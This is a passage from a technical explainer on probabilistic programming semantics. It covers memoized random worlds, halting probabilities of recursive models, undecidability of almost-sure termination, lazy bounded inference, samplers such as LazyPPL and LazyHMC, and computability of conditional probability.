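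*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) cites a related theorem by Robert Aumann that standard measure theory has no satisfactory space of functions on the real numbers, because applying a function to an argument is not a measurable operation. Quasi-Borel spaces, the alternative that Dash and colleagues use, allow programs to apply functions but contain no white noise. One can also treat the table as changeable memory, but then there is no general guarantee that the order of the lines doesn't matter. Kaddar and Staton tried to prove this for memo-tables with existing methods but could not. Dash and colleagues had listed the uncountable case as an open question in 2022, though they noted that it caused no trouble in their code.

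Kaddar and Staton's model was the first to solve a restricted version of the problem. It replaces real numbers with pure names, which a program can only test for equality. A world in this model is a finite table with a row for each memoized function, a column for each name, and true or false in every cell. Creating a new name adds a column, and the model fills its cells at random according to each function's probability of being true. Kaddar and Staton prove that reordering independent lines of a program or deleting unused ones doesn't change the program's meaning in this model.

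Kaddar and Staton's proof applies to a severely restricted language, which has no recursion and whose memoized functions can return only true or false. The proof covers a function that flips the same coin for every name, and one that looks up another memoized function at a fixed name. It does not cover a function that looks up another at the name it receives, which excludes even a function that is true exactly where another is false. They call it a "grand challenge" to extend the proof to all functions that a program can define.

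Later work has studied related problems. *Probabilistic programming interfaces for random graphs* (2023) studies programs that draw points from a random network and check whether two of them are connected. This check must also give the same answer every time. The paper proves that the possible meanings of such a language correspond to graphons, which graph theorists use to describe the limits of ever larger networks. Ho and colleagues build their 2026 model around an operation that creates a fresh random variable, and prove that the laws about reordered and unused draws still hold in it.

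## When does a recursive model give definite probabilities?

A question about house 12, or about day 7 of the sprinkler, takes a limited number of random choices to answer. Other recursive models have no such limit, because one random choice can lead to several more. Imagine a plant in which every shoot either ends in a flower or forks into two new shoots, and the probability of forking is p. This program counts the flowers on one plant:

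```
flowers() = if flip(p) then flowers() + flowers() else 1
```

A linguist would write the same process as a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols until only words remain. The symbol S becomes "S S" with probability p and the word "x" with probability 1 − p, so a sentence is a string of x's, one for each flower. Probability theorists call this a branching process, a standard model of whether a family line dies out.

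Suppose p is 2/3. A plant has one flower with probability 1/3. It has two flowers if the stem forks once and both shoots end, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27. Plants with three flowers come in two shapes and have probability 8/243 in total. These three probabilities add up to about 0.44, and including plants with more flowers brings the total closer to 0.5 but never above it. The other half of the probability belongs to plants that grow forever, for which the program never returns a number.

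We can find the missing half without listing any plants. Let q be the probability that a call to `flowers` halts. A call halts if it stops at once, or if it forks and both of the new calls halt, so

q = (1 − p) + p q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p. When p is 2/3, they are 1 and 1/2, and the correct one is 1/2. The probability that the plant is complete within a given number of levels starts at 0 for no levels. Putting each value into the right-hand side of the equation gives the value for one more level: 0.333, 0.407, 0.444, 0.465 and so on. The values keep rising towards 1/2 but never pass it, because a value below 1/2 always leads to another value below 1/2.

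This equation defines the halting probability in terms of itself. The halting probability is the equation's least fixed point, meaning the smallest value that satisfies it. *P(Expression|Grammar)* (2022) gives the same result for the total probability of all the grammar's sentences, which is the smaller of 1 and 1/p − 1.

Larger models have one such equation for each kind of shoot, symbol or function. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that the least fixed point gives the halting probabilities for branching processes, grammars and recursive Markov chains, which are finite random processes that can call each other. Etessami (2012) showed in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* how to approximate the solution efficiently for branching processes and grammars. *Exact Recursive Probabilistic Programming*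 (2022) applies the idea to a whole programming language by defining a program's meaning as the least fixed point of its equations. Exact inference in that language is still intractable in general, because even programs without recursion can express any network of discrete random variables.

### Admissible programs

Goodman and colleagues use halting probabilities to decide which Church programs describe a distribution. The probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its random choices. A program's weight is the sum of the probabilities of all its finite runs, and the program is admissible if its weight is one. The weight of `flowers` is q, so the program is admissible exactly when p is at most 1/2.

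Admissibility therefore means almost-sure termination, which allows endless runs as long as their total probability is zero. Even `flip(0.2)` has an endless run if it is built from fair coin flips. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, build a biased coin by comparing random binary digits with the binary digits of the desired probability (0.00110011… for 0.2). The program stops at the first digit that differs and returns true if the random digit is smaller. This takes two fair flips on average. The program would run for ever only if the flips matched every digit, which has probability zero.

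Memoization complicates the definition. Formally, `mem` colours the whole endless street at once, so each complete colouring has probability zero and the sum would be zero too. Goodman and colleagues solve this by grouping all runs that agree on the houses the program looks up, then adding the probabilities of the groups.

A Church query is well defined if the model and the condition are both admissible and the condition has a non-zero probability of being true. An example from *P(Expression|Grammar)* shows that an admissible model is not enough. A grammar picks either 0 or a fixed formula v, each with probability 1/2, so it always halts after one flip. The probability that it picks a formula equal to zero everywhere is 1 if v is zero everywhere and 1/2 otherwise. But a theorem by Daniel Richardson implies that no algorithm can compute this probability for every v built from ordinary functions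 such as sines, exponentials and absolute values.

*Probabilistic Programming* (Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues, 2014) uses a different convention, which ignores the endless runs and rescales the probabilities of the finite ones to add up to one. For the plant with p = 2/3, this doubles every probability, so one flower has probability 2/3 and two flowers have probability 4/27. A plant with p = 1/3 has exactly the same probabilities, so under this convention the number of flowers doesn't distinguish a plant that usually forks from one that usually doesn't.

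Rescaling amounts to conditioning on the program having halted. Gordon and colleagues point out that an endless loop can therefore have the same effect as an observation. If the lawn program loops forever on dry mornings, rescaling the remaining runs gives the familiar 0.71 probability of rain. This is mathematically convenient, but a machine running the program would loop forever on 72% of mornings. With rescaling, an accidental endless loop would also change an agent's beliefs as if the agent had observed something. Church's rule, which leaves the query undefined, seems safer for a model of the world.

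### Certain to halt, but with no average running time

When p is 1/2, both solutions of the equation for q are 1, so the plant stops growing with probability one, but the average number of calls in a run is infinite. If E is this average, then E = 1 + 2pE, because the first call makes two more with probability p. The average is 5 calls when p is 0.4, 50 when p is 0.49, and 500 when p is 0.499. When p is 1/2, the equation becomes E = 1 + E, which no finite number satisfies.

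Most runs are nevertheless short, and half stop after a single call. But about 1 run in 125 makes more than 10,000 calls, and about 1 in 1,250 more than a million. In *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Unbounded Recursion*, Brázdil, Kiefer and colleagues (2010) prove that for recursive programs of this kind, the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length if the average running time is finite. If the average is infinite, the probability falls much more slowly, roughly like a power of the length. An agent with a deadline would want a finite average running time as well as a halting probability of one.

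### Endless plants that do no harm

The trouble with `flowers` is that it has to finish the plant before it can return a total. Another program could return the plant itself:

```
plant() = if flip(p) then fork(plant(), plant()) else flower
```

A lazy machine can work out facts about the lower part of any plant, even when p is 1 and every plant is endless. It needs one flip to find out whether the stem forks, and at most three to find out how many of the stem's shoots fork again. But it still can't reliably count the flowers when p is 2/3, because half of the time the count never finishes.

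Whether a program halts therefore depends on the question and on the order of evaluation. Church evaluates arguments eagerly, so it would try to build the whole plant before returning it. In Church, `plant` has the same weight as `flowers`, and the endless `sprinkler` list has weight zero. This is why *Generative models*, a chapter of the online textbook that teaches Church, tells programmers to make sure every random recursion halts with probability one. Church programs can still describe endless worlds through memoized functions.

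Laziness can also shorten a long computation. Brázdil and colleagues consider random trees that grow like the plant with p = 1/2, so their average size is infinite. Each end of the tree holds a 0 or a 1, chosen by a fair coin, and the forks alternate between "and" and "or". To find the value at the root, the program evaluates the left branch of a fork first and looks at the right branch only if the left one doesn't determine the fork's value. This takes about seven steps on average.

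*Almost Sure Productivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2018) defines the property that an endless stream should have instead of halting. A stream is almost surely productive if, with probability one, it never stops producing items. A stream that flips a coin before each item and flips again after tails has this property, because with probability one it eventually gets heads. A stream that flips a coin only once, at the start, and produces nothing if it lands tails does not have this property.

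One of their examples behaves much like the plant. With probability p the stream produces an item and continues, and otherwise it calls itself and throws away the first item of the result. It is productive when p is above 1/2, but not when p is below 1/2, because the number of items to throw away then grows faster than the number produced. Their simpler test compares the average numbers of items produced and thrown away, and it is inconclusive when p is exactly 1/2. There, the number of items still to be thrown away follows a fair random walk, which returns to zero with probability one, so the stream never stalls for good, but the average wait for the next item is infinite.

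### Three programs that refer to themselves

Instead of following runs, a computer can treat the probability of each result as an unknown and solve for it. Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, do this for programs in which a call can lead to another call with the same arguments. For example, a program can condition on wet grass by generating mornings until it gets a wet one:

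```
guess() =
    rain      = flip(0.2)
    sprinkler = flip(0.1)
    if rain or sprinkler then return rain else return guess()
```

The program would run forever if every morning were dry, so the exact algorithm of Koller and colleagues would not halt on it. But the probability r that `guess` returns true satisfies r = 0.20 + 0.72r, so r is about 0.71. The algorithm of Stuhlmüller and Goodman builds such equations automatically and solves them by methods such as fixed-point iteration, which starts with an estimate and repeatedly puts the result back into the equation. Stuhlmüller and Goodman define the value only when the equations have a unique solution.

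Equations may have solutions even when the program never halts. Each of these lines is a separate program:

```
f() = f()
f() = not f()
f() = if flip(e) then true else not f()
```

Let r be the probability that f returns true, and assume for now that f always returns something. In the first program, "f returns f", the equation is r = r, so every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. In the second, "f returns not f", the equation is r = 1 − r, and the only solution is 1/2. A definite truth value would have to be its own opposite, but a probability can satisfy the equation because two separate calls only need to have the same distribution. If f were memoized, both calls would have to return the same value, which would be a contradiction. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that consult them, also use probabilities to avoid such contradictions.

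Neither program ever returns a value. If we drop the assumption and use separate unknowns for "true" and "false", the least fixed point is zero for both, so each program has weight zero and its distribution is undefined in Church. The value 1/2 is a consistent belief about "f returns not f", but nobody could confirm it by running the program and counting the results.

The third program has an escape clause, which gives every call a probability e of returning true immediately. Its equation is

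r = e + (1 − e)(1 − r), so r = 1/(2 − e)

For any e above zero, the program halts with probability one after 1/e calls on average, so anyone can check the frequency 1/(2 − e) by running it. Gordon and colleagues work out the case e = 1/2 as a loop that negates its answer until a fair coin stops it, and get 2/3. The result is 0.526 when e is 0.1 and 0.5025 when e is 0.01. It tends to 1/2, the fixed point of "f returns not f", as e approaches zero.

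The clause also makes fixed-point iteration converge. Without it, a starting guess of 0 leads to 1, then 0, then 1, alternating forever. When e is 0.1, the guesses are 0, 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and so on. They still fall alternately below and above 0.526, but their distance from it shrinks by a tenth at each step.

Adding the same clause to "f returns f" gives r = e + (1 − e)r, and the only solution is r = 1, however small e is. If the clause returns false instead, the answer is 0, and if it flips a fair coin, the answer is 1/2. The table compares the two programs when e is 0.01:

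| The escape clause returns | Probability of true in "f returns f" | Probability of true in "f returns not f" |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0.5025 |
| false | 0 | 0.4975 |
| a fair coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The clause's effect on "f returns not f" vanishes as e approaches zero, but the answer for "f returns f" depends entirely on the clause. So an agent that cuts off every regress with a default answer would get that default back for "f returns f", and might mistake it for a fact about the program.

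### No general test for halting

An agent might want to check that a model is admissible before using it. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, prove that no procedure can do this for every program. They take a program Q that makes no random choices and number its possible inputs from 0. A new program flips a fair coin until it comes up heads, counts the tails, and runs Q on the input with that number. Every input has a non-zero probability, so the new program halts with probability one exactly when Q halts on all of its inputs. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary Q does so.

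Experiments would help little. For example, if Q halts on every input except number 30, the new program runs forever with probability 1/2³¹, about one in two billion.

Almost-sure termination is harder to establish than ordinary halting. If an ordinary program halts, running it for long enough will prove it. Running a probabilistic program in every possible way for a limited time gives only a lower bound on its halting probability. If Q halts on its first ten inputs, for example, the new program halts with probability at least 0.999. Kaminski and Katoen show that these lower bounds can come as close to the true probability as one likes, but that no general method gives upper bounds that do the same. A device that could solve the ordinary halting problem could confirm that a program's average running time is finite whenever that is true, but it still could not confirm almost-sure termination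 in every case where it holds.

Almost-sure termination is easier to check in simpler languages. Kobayashi, Dal Lago and Grellois (2018), in *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs*, note that it is decidable for recursive Markov chains, which include the plant. They prove that it becomes undecidable when functions can take other functions as arguments, even if the language without its random choices is too weak to express every computation.

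### Proving that a particular program halts

Researchers can still prove termination for many individual programs. *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination (Extended Version)* (Heijltjes, 2026) extends the types of a small language to record the probability of each way a program can end. Suppose each pass through a loop ends in heads with probability 1/2, ends in tails with probability 1/4, and repeats with probability 1/4. The type of the whole loop leaves out the repeats and multiplies the other probabilities by 4/3, which gives 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails. These add up to one, so the loop halts with probability one.

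The method relies on each pass having the same non-zero chance of leaving the loop. A shrinking chance may not be enough. For example, if the chance of leaving is 1/4 on the first pass, then 1/9, 1/16, …, the probability of never leaving is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2. Because Heijltjes requires fixed probabilities, the system is easy to use but rejects many programs that halt.

A fixed chance of stopping at each call doesn't always make a recursive program halt with probability one, because one call can make two more. Suppose every shoot of the plant with p = 2/3 has an extra 1% chance of stopping before it can fork. The probability of forking falls only to 0.66, and the probability that the plant eventually stops growing rises from 0.5 to about 0.515. The extra chance would have to be at least 25% for that probability to reach one.

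A proof about programs like these can use a certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to each program state. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) combines two kinds of certificate. The first, a supermartingale, never rises on average from one step to the next. The second, a variant, is never negative, and at each step it has at least some minimum probability of falling by at least some minimum amount.

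For the plant with p = 1/2, the number of unfinished shoots starts at 1, and each step raises or lowers it by one with equal probability. Because the average never rises above 1, the chance that the number reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. It can't stay between 1 and 1,000 forever, because there is always some chance that the next thousand shoots all end in flowers. It must therefore fall to zero with probability at least 0.999. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, so the plant stops growing with probability one. When p is 2/3, the number of unfinished shoots rises by 1/3 per step on average, so the proof fails, and the plant can grow forever.

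*Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* proves that its rules are complete for general Markov processes, so a certificate exists whenever the program is certain to reach its goal. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider range of properties. This doesn't contradict Kaminski and Katoen, because a certificate can exist even when there is no general way to find it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes finding one as the main practical difficulty. If the search fails, the program may not halt with probability one, and *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) develops methods for proving that it doesn't.

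## How can an agent learn from evidence when most of its model is unevaluated?

Suppose the gardener wants to know whether it rained on day 3. The weather program has to generate only days 0 to 3, and it gives a probability of 0.2. If the gardener also remembers rain on day 13, the program has to generate ten more days, because the memory changes that probability. Rain on day 4 would raise the probability for day 3 to 0.6, but the effect halves with each further day, so rain on day 13 raises it only to 0.2008.

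A lazy machine can skip an unused random choice, but not an observation, because each observation multiplies the run's weight by a score, which is the probability of that observation in that run. Runs with a dry day 13 score 0 and drop out. Less reliable evidence gives scores between 0 and 1. For example, if a neighbour who is right nine times out of ten reports rain on day 3, the rainy runs score 0.9 and the dry ones 0.1. The probability of rain becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. If the machine skipped this score because no later line uses it, the probability would stay at 0.2.

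### An endless stream of observations

Dash and colleagues prove that no cleverer implementation could remove this asymmetry. Suppose that a language did allow lazy streams of observations. For any Turing machine M, someone could then write:

```
watch(n) =
    if M halts at step n then score(0) else score(1)
    return "fine" followed by watch(n + 1)
```

To answer the query "what is the first item of `watch(1)`?", a lazy machine would find "fine" after one step and leave the rest of the stream suspended. But the weight of the run is the product of all the scores in the stream. That product is 0 if M ever halts, even at step 1,000, because one of the scores is then 0, and it is 1 if M never halts. A sampler must discard the run if the weight is 0 and keep it if the weight is 1, so it would have to determine whether M ever halts, which no procedure can do for every M.

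This is the idea behind the paper's Proposition 2.2. The proof assumes only that the language obeys the usual laws for random choices and scores, and that an endless stream whose scores are all 1 behaves like an ordinary lazy stream.

LazyPPL therefore has two types of program. The first describes probability distributions, has no scores, and can be lazy and endless. The second can also contain scores for observations, and it can draw an infinite world from a program of the first type before scoring it. To fit a function with infinitely many pieces to six data points, a programmer draws the function lazily and then writes six scores, each of which forces the function to be evaluated at one of those points.

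An observation can still depend on an unpredictable amount of the world. Crăciun and colleagues use the example of a walker who starts between 0 and 3 units from home and takes random steps of up to one unit in either direction. The walker stops on reaching home or after walking a set total distance, and the evidence is that the odometer then reads about 1.1. The program describes an endless walk, but the score depends only on the steps up to the stop, which are finite in number with probability one. Crăciun and colleagues don't consider the ban on endless observations a real limitation, because an observation in any language has to finish before it can contribute a score. An embedded agent also has only finitely many observations to score.

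### Bounds from part of a model

The exact algorithm of Koller and colleagues halts only if every possible run halts. *Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming* (Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that avoids this requirement by returning a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. The algorithm expands the definitions that the query and the evidence depend on, down to a chosen depth. It assigns everything below that depth a value written as a star, which stands for the unknown result of the remaining computation. It then treats the star as an ordinary value in its calculations, and the star's probability measures how much is still undecided.

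Their running example is a random list of the letters a and b. At each position, the list stops with probability 0.5, continues with an a with probability 0.3, or continues with a b with probability 0.2. The query is whether the list contains a b. If the machine examines a certain number of letters and also checks whether the list goes on after them, the probabilities are:

| Letters examined | b found | List ended without b | Undecided | Bounds on "contains b" |
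|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.695 | 0.045 | 0.26 to 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.7085 | 0.0135 | 0.2780 to 0.2915 |

The lower bound assumes that no undecided list contains a b, and the upper bound assumes that they all do. The true probability x satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.3x, so it is 2/7, or about 0.2857. Each further letter shrinks the gap between the bounds to three tenths of its size, and after ten letters the gap is about three millionths. An agent can stop after two letters if its decision depends only on whether the probability is above a quarter.

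Many results don't depend on the star, so it does not spread through the whole calculation. For example, once the machine finds a b at the head of the list, the answer is "true" whatever the tail contains. Pfeffer and colleagues build this rule into the tables of probabilities that their algorithm multiplies together, so a star in one branch has no effect on runs that take another.

Evidence makes the bounds harder to calculate, because the machine may not know whether an undecided list fits the evidence. In that case it uses a score of 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound. Suppose the agent learns that the list contains an a. After three letters, these are the lists that fit the evidence or might fit it:

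| What the first three letters show | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both letters found | 0.15 |
| a found, list ended without b | 0.2085 |
| a found, b undecided | 0.0135 |
| b found, a undecided | 0.004 |

These add up to 0.376, the most the total weight can be. The probability of a b is therefore at least 0.15 / 0.376, or 0.399. The probability of no b is at least 0.2085 / 0.376, or 0.555, which leaves at most 0.445 for a b. The exact answer is 3/7, or about 0.429, which is higher than 2/7 because the evidence rules out the empty list, which was half of all cases.

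Pfeffer and colleagues prove that expanding the model further never loosens the bounds, as long as the expansion adds no new evidence. An agent with many memories could start with those closest to the question, as the gardener might ignore day 13 when asking about day 3. But the bounds then apply only to the answer given the memories included so far, and the answer given all of them may fall outside. The guarantee also requires an exact method for the finite part of the model, so it doesn't cover one of their two implementations, which uses an approximate method.

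### Two tests, and a program that defeats the bounds

One test uses a system with 15 states, 0 to 14. From state s, the system moves up one state with probability s/14 and otherwise moves down one, until it reaches either end. At each step it also emits a signal that is true with probability s/14. Given the first ten signals, the algorithm had to find the probability that the system would reach state 14 before state 0. The system reaches one end or the other with probability one, but there is no limit on how long that takes. At depth 40, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the probability were 0.0072 apart after less than a second. A Metropolis-Hastings sampler, the usual method for such programs at the time, still had an error of 0.047 after about an hour. A simpler sampler that weights complete runs never finished.

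The other test uses a random grammar to estimate the probability that a sentence contains "de", given that it contains "a". In the first version, every sentence is finite with probability one, and the bounds nearly met at a depth of 21. In the second version, some sentences are endless. The bounds narrowed more slowly there, but they still showed that the Metropolis-Hastings sampler's estimate after 100 seconds was wrong, since it was 0.001, well outside them. That sampler later ran out of memory after creating more than five million variables. The simpler sampler gave no estimate because it got stuck on the first endless sentence it generated.

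These models are small, and the samplers were not lazy. Computing time for the grammar also rose steeply with depth. The results are most encouraging for questions like the one about the 15 states, where most of the probability is settled early.

For some infinite models, the bounds never improve. In Pfeffer and colleagues' "f returns f" program, every call passes the star up unchanged, so the bounds are 0 and 1 at every depth. These bounds show that the program doesn't determine the probability, which a default answer at the cut-off would hide.

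### Changing a world a little at a time

An agent can also estimate an answer by sampling. The simplest method runs the program many times and counts each result in proportion to its weight. Dash and colleagues include it in LazyPPL but find that it is usually not very accurate for a practical number of runs. When the evidence is detailed, very few random worlds fit it well.

The Metropolis-Hastings method keeps one world and changes it repeatedly. At each step it proposes a new world. If the new world's weight is at least as large as the old one's, the method accepts the new world. Otherwise it accepts the new world with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old weight.

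To see why this works, consider two worlds A and B with weights w(A) and w(B). Let m be the probability of drawing A from the unconditioned model and then proposing B, and suppose that drawing B and proposing A has the same probability. If the sampler visits worlds in proportion to their conditioned probabilities, it moves from A to B at a rate proportional to

m × w(A) × min(1, w(B)/w(A)) = m × min(w(A), w(B))

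The rate from B to A is the same, so the proportions stay as they are. When the neighbour reports rain, a rainy world has weight 0.9 and a dry one 0.1. If each proposal redraws the weather, the sampler leaves a rainy world with probability 0.8 × 1/9 and a dry one with probability 0.2. In the long run it spends 69% of its time in rainy worlds, which is the correct probability of rain given the report.

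LazyPPL applies this to its infinite tree of random numbers. The proposal redraws each number in the tree with probability p. Because the tree is infinite, the machine decides whether to redraw a number only when a run of the program reads it. Dash and colleagues prove that the acceptance rule needs only the ratio of the two scores, so numbers that neither run reads are not part of the calculation.

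Fitting a straight line to some points illustrates the method. The program reads two numbers from the tree, one for the slope and one for the height. If p is 0.5, a quarter of the proposals change neither number, a quarter change only the slope, a quarter only the height, and a quarter both. Changing one number at a time works well when the two are independent, and changing both works better when they are correlated.

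Standard convergence theorems don't apply to this sampler because the tree is infinite. The theorems require that a sampler can reach every set of positive probability. After any finite number of steps, each of the tree's infinitely many numbers has some chance of never having changed, so with probability one at least one is still the original. The sampler therefore can't reach any tree that differs from the starting tree everywhere, although almost all trees do. Dash and colleagues argue that this does no harm in practice, because any finite collection of samples reads only finitely many numbers. They also suggest redrawing the whole tree occasionally, which fixes the problem and can free a sampler that is stuck on one of several good explanations.

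Another common sampler changes one random number at each step. It can't pick one uniformly from an infinite tree, so LazyPPL picks from those that the current run read. It finds them by inspecting the computer's memory to see which parts of the tree Haskell has evaluated. If the current run read four numbers and the proposed run reads five, the sampler chose this change with probability 1/4 but would choose the reverse change with probability 1/5, so the acceptance ratio is the ratio of scores multiplied by 4/5.

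Dash and colleagues report that these samplers took about 2 seconds to fit a straight line and about 18 seconds to run a million steps with an endless piecewise line. They did not compare the samplers systematically with others, but they expect methods designed for a particular model to be faster.

### Using gradients

Unlike these two samplers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses information about which changes would improve the fit. It treats the current world as the position of a particle on a frictionless surface that is lower where the fit is better. It gives the particle a random push, follows its slide for several short steps, and proposes the world where it ends up. The gradient, which measures how the score responds to a small change in each random number, determines how the particle speeds up or slows down. A final acceptance step corrects the error from moving in short steps instead of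 along a smooth curve.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo normally requires a fixed, finite list of numbers. LazyHMC (Crăciun et al., August 2026) shows that the gradient and the acceptance ratio each need only finitely many terms, even when the tree is infinite.

For the gradient, they divide the space of all trees into regions. Within each region, the score is a smooth function of a fixed, finite set of numbers, so its gradient with respect to every other number is zero. The set can differ between regions, and its size need not be bounded across the whole space. The gradient may not exist at the boundaries, but a random tree lies on a boundary with probability zero. They prove that every program in a simple core language has this property, and check it separately for programs that search an endless list. A score that depended on every number in the tree would lack this property, but no program could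 compute such a score exactly.

The acceptance ratio compares the probabilities of the numbers and their momenta before and after the slide. Each number q and its momentum p have independent normal distributions, so their joint density is proportional to e^(−(q² + p²)/2). Crăciun and colleagues choose the steps so that, where the gradient is zero, each one simply rotates the pair through an angle θ:

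q′ = q cos θ + p sin θ

p′ = p cos θ − q sin θ

A rotation leaves q² + p² unchanged, so it preserves the density. Every untouched number contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the ratio, so the infinite product reduces to a finite one. The usual version of the method moves q in a straight line, which doesn't preserve the density, so a program using it has to track every number it reads and treat the others separately.

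In the paper's example of a function with flat steps, a slide passes from a region where the score depends on two steps to one where it depends on three. The gradient acts on the heights of the steps but not on where they end, because moving an end slightly doesn't change which data points lie on which step. The momentum still moves the ends, and after four short moves the score depends on the third step too. The gradient then starts to adjust that step's height.

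Crăciun and colleagues compared several versions of LazyHMC with LazyPPL's older sampler and with NP-HMC, an earlier gradient method that adds dimensions when a run needs them. These are the results for the simplest version on three of their problems:

| Problem and measure | LazyHMC | LazyPPL's older sampler | NP-HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a success of probability 0.2: distance from the true distribution | 0.0115 | 0.0146 | 0.034 |
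| Clusters of unknown number: fit to new data (true model −143.73) | −147.74 | −147.62 | −147.75 |
| Clusters: total minutes | 72 | 41 | 27 |
| Polynomial of unknown degree: fit to new data (true model 3.82) | −4.69 | −13.11 | −7.35 |
| Polynomial: total minutes | 23.2 | 17.2 | 233.7 |

The gradient helped most with the polynomial. LazyHMC mostly found the true degree, 5, while the older sampler was mostly stuck at 7. But the fit varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 for LazyHMC and 9.7 for the older sampler. In the clustering problem, LazyHMC was the slowest of the three and no more accurate. For the random walker, LazyHMC produced the equivalent of about 20 independent samples per second, against 0.18 for NP-HMC. These speed comparisons are rough because NP-HMC runs in Python and the others in Haskell.

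Crăciun and colleagues think a person will probably have to guide the sampler in large models, because they don't expect a fully automatic method to be enough. They prove that once samples follow the correct distribution, they will continue to follow it. They don't prove that a sampler will reach that distribution from an arbitrary starting point, or show how long it would take, and such proofs are rare for general probabilistic languages. An agent that uses a sampler therefore can't usually tell from the samples alone how wrong its answer might be.

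### Guaranteed bounds for loops

Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, describe an error in a widely used tool, the Hamiltonian sampler in the programming system Pyro. The sampler relied on an undocumented assumption that every run of a program makes the same number of random choices. A program with a loop that repeats a random number of times breaks this assumption, and the sampler returned a plausible but incorrect distribution for it. Researchers noticed the error because the results contradicted bounds they had calculated by another method.

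Zaiser and colleagues compute such bounds for programs whose variables are whole numbers. Their opening example is a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel. Someone throws a die until it shows a 6, and every throw turns out to be even. How many throws did it take on average? The answer is 1.5, because a long run of throws would probably have included an odd number, so the evidence favours short runs. Most people say three, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6. In a survey on the mathematician Gil Kalai's blog, only 27% of participants chose 1.5.

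Their simpler method runs the loop a fixed number of times and tracks the probability that it is still going, called the residual mass, which plays the same role as the star. After two throws, the probability of having stopped with a 6 on the first throw is 1/6, of having stopped on the second is 1/18, and of having seen an odd number is 2/3, which leaves a residual mass of 1/9. Allowing for all of the residual mass to end in any one of these results, the bounds on the probability of a single throw, given the evidence, are 0.5 and 1.25. An upper bound above one is useless, but after six throws the bounds are 0.664 and 0.673, and the true value is 2/3.

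These bounds converge to the true probability if the program halts with probability one. They can't converge for the plant that forks with probability 2/3, because half of all such plants grow forever and the residual mass therefore never falls below 1/2. The probability of exactly one flower is 1/3, but the upper bound never falls below 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

Residual mass also gives no upper limit on an average. Even if only one run in a million is unfinished, that run might continue for a billion more throws. Zaiser and colleagues handle this with a second method, which finds a simple distribution that lies above the true one everywhere. For the die, suppose that the weight of runs about to make another throw after n throws is at most αⁿ, for some α between 1/3 and 1. The next throw is a 2 or a 4 with probability 1/3, which leaves at most

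(1/3) × αⁿ = (1/(3α)) × αⁿ⁺¹

for runs that have made n + 1 throws. Each pass therefore shrinks the bound by a factor c = 1/(3α), which is less than one. Adding up all the passes multiplies the weight leaving the loop by at most 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c). With α = 1/2, the probability of taking exactly n throws and seeing no odd number is at most (1/2)ⁿ. This falls fast enough to give a finite bound on the average. Their tool, Diabolo, searches for such bounds automatically, and after running 40 passes of the loop explicitly it places the average between 1.499 and 1.501.

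Diabolo found bounds of this kind for 37 of 43 test programs with loops, taking at most three seconds on each. Of the other six, one timed out and five have no such bound. At least three of these have an infinite average running time, which always rules out this kind of bound. The plant with p = 1/2 would have no such bound for the same reason. The bounds can also be loose. For one random walk whose average duration is 2, Diabolo could only place the average between 1.999 and 2.542.

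### Evidence that no program can use

Sometimes no program can compute what an agent should believe after seeing evidence, however long it runs. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the computability of conditional probability* that a program can sometimes sample two random quantities together even though no program can compute the distribution of one given the exact value of the other.

For example, suppose a program picks Turing machine number n with probability 1/2ⁿ and flips a hidden fair coin. It then writes an endless row of binary digits. The kth digit is a new coin flip if machine n has not halted within k steps, and otherwise it repeats the hidden coin. A lazy program can describe the whole row because finding the kth digit requires running the machine for at most k steps.

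Suppose an agent learns n and the entire row, and wants the probability that the hidden coin came up heads. If machine n halts, the probability is 0 or 1, because the row ends in endless copies of the coin. If the machine never halts, the row contains no information about the coin, and the probability is 1/2. A program that could compute this probability from the row, even to within 0.1, could therefore determine which machines halt.

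The problem comes from evidence of unlimited precision. Given only the first k digits, the agent can compute an exact answer by running the machine for k steps. The answer is the coin's value if the machine has halted, and a probability of 1/2 otherwise. But the agent can't tell in general whether more digits would change that 1/2 into a certainty. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also prove that the conditional distribution becomes computable if the measurement includes independent random noise with a sufficiently smooth distribution. This noise obscures the distant digits, so slightly inaccurate instruments can let an agent work out what to believe in cases where it couldn't with perfect ones.

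## Can a model include the machine that runs it?

The programs so far describe weather, houses and plants, but not the computer that runs them. An embedded agent has to include its own computer in its model, because its calculations and actions are part of the world. In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, Wentworth shows how to write such a model for a Turing machine whose read-write head has finitely many internal states.

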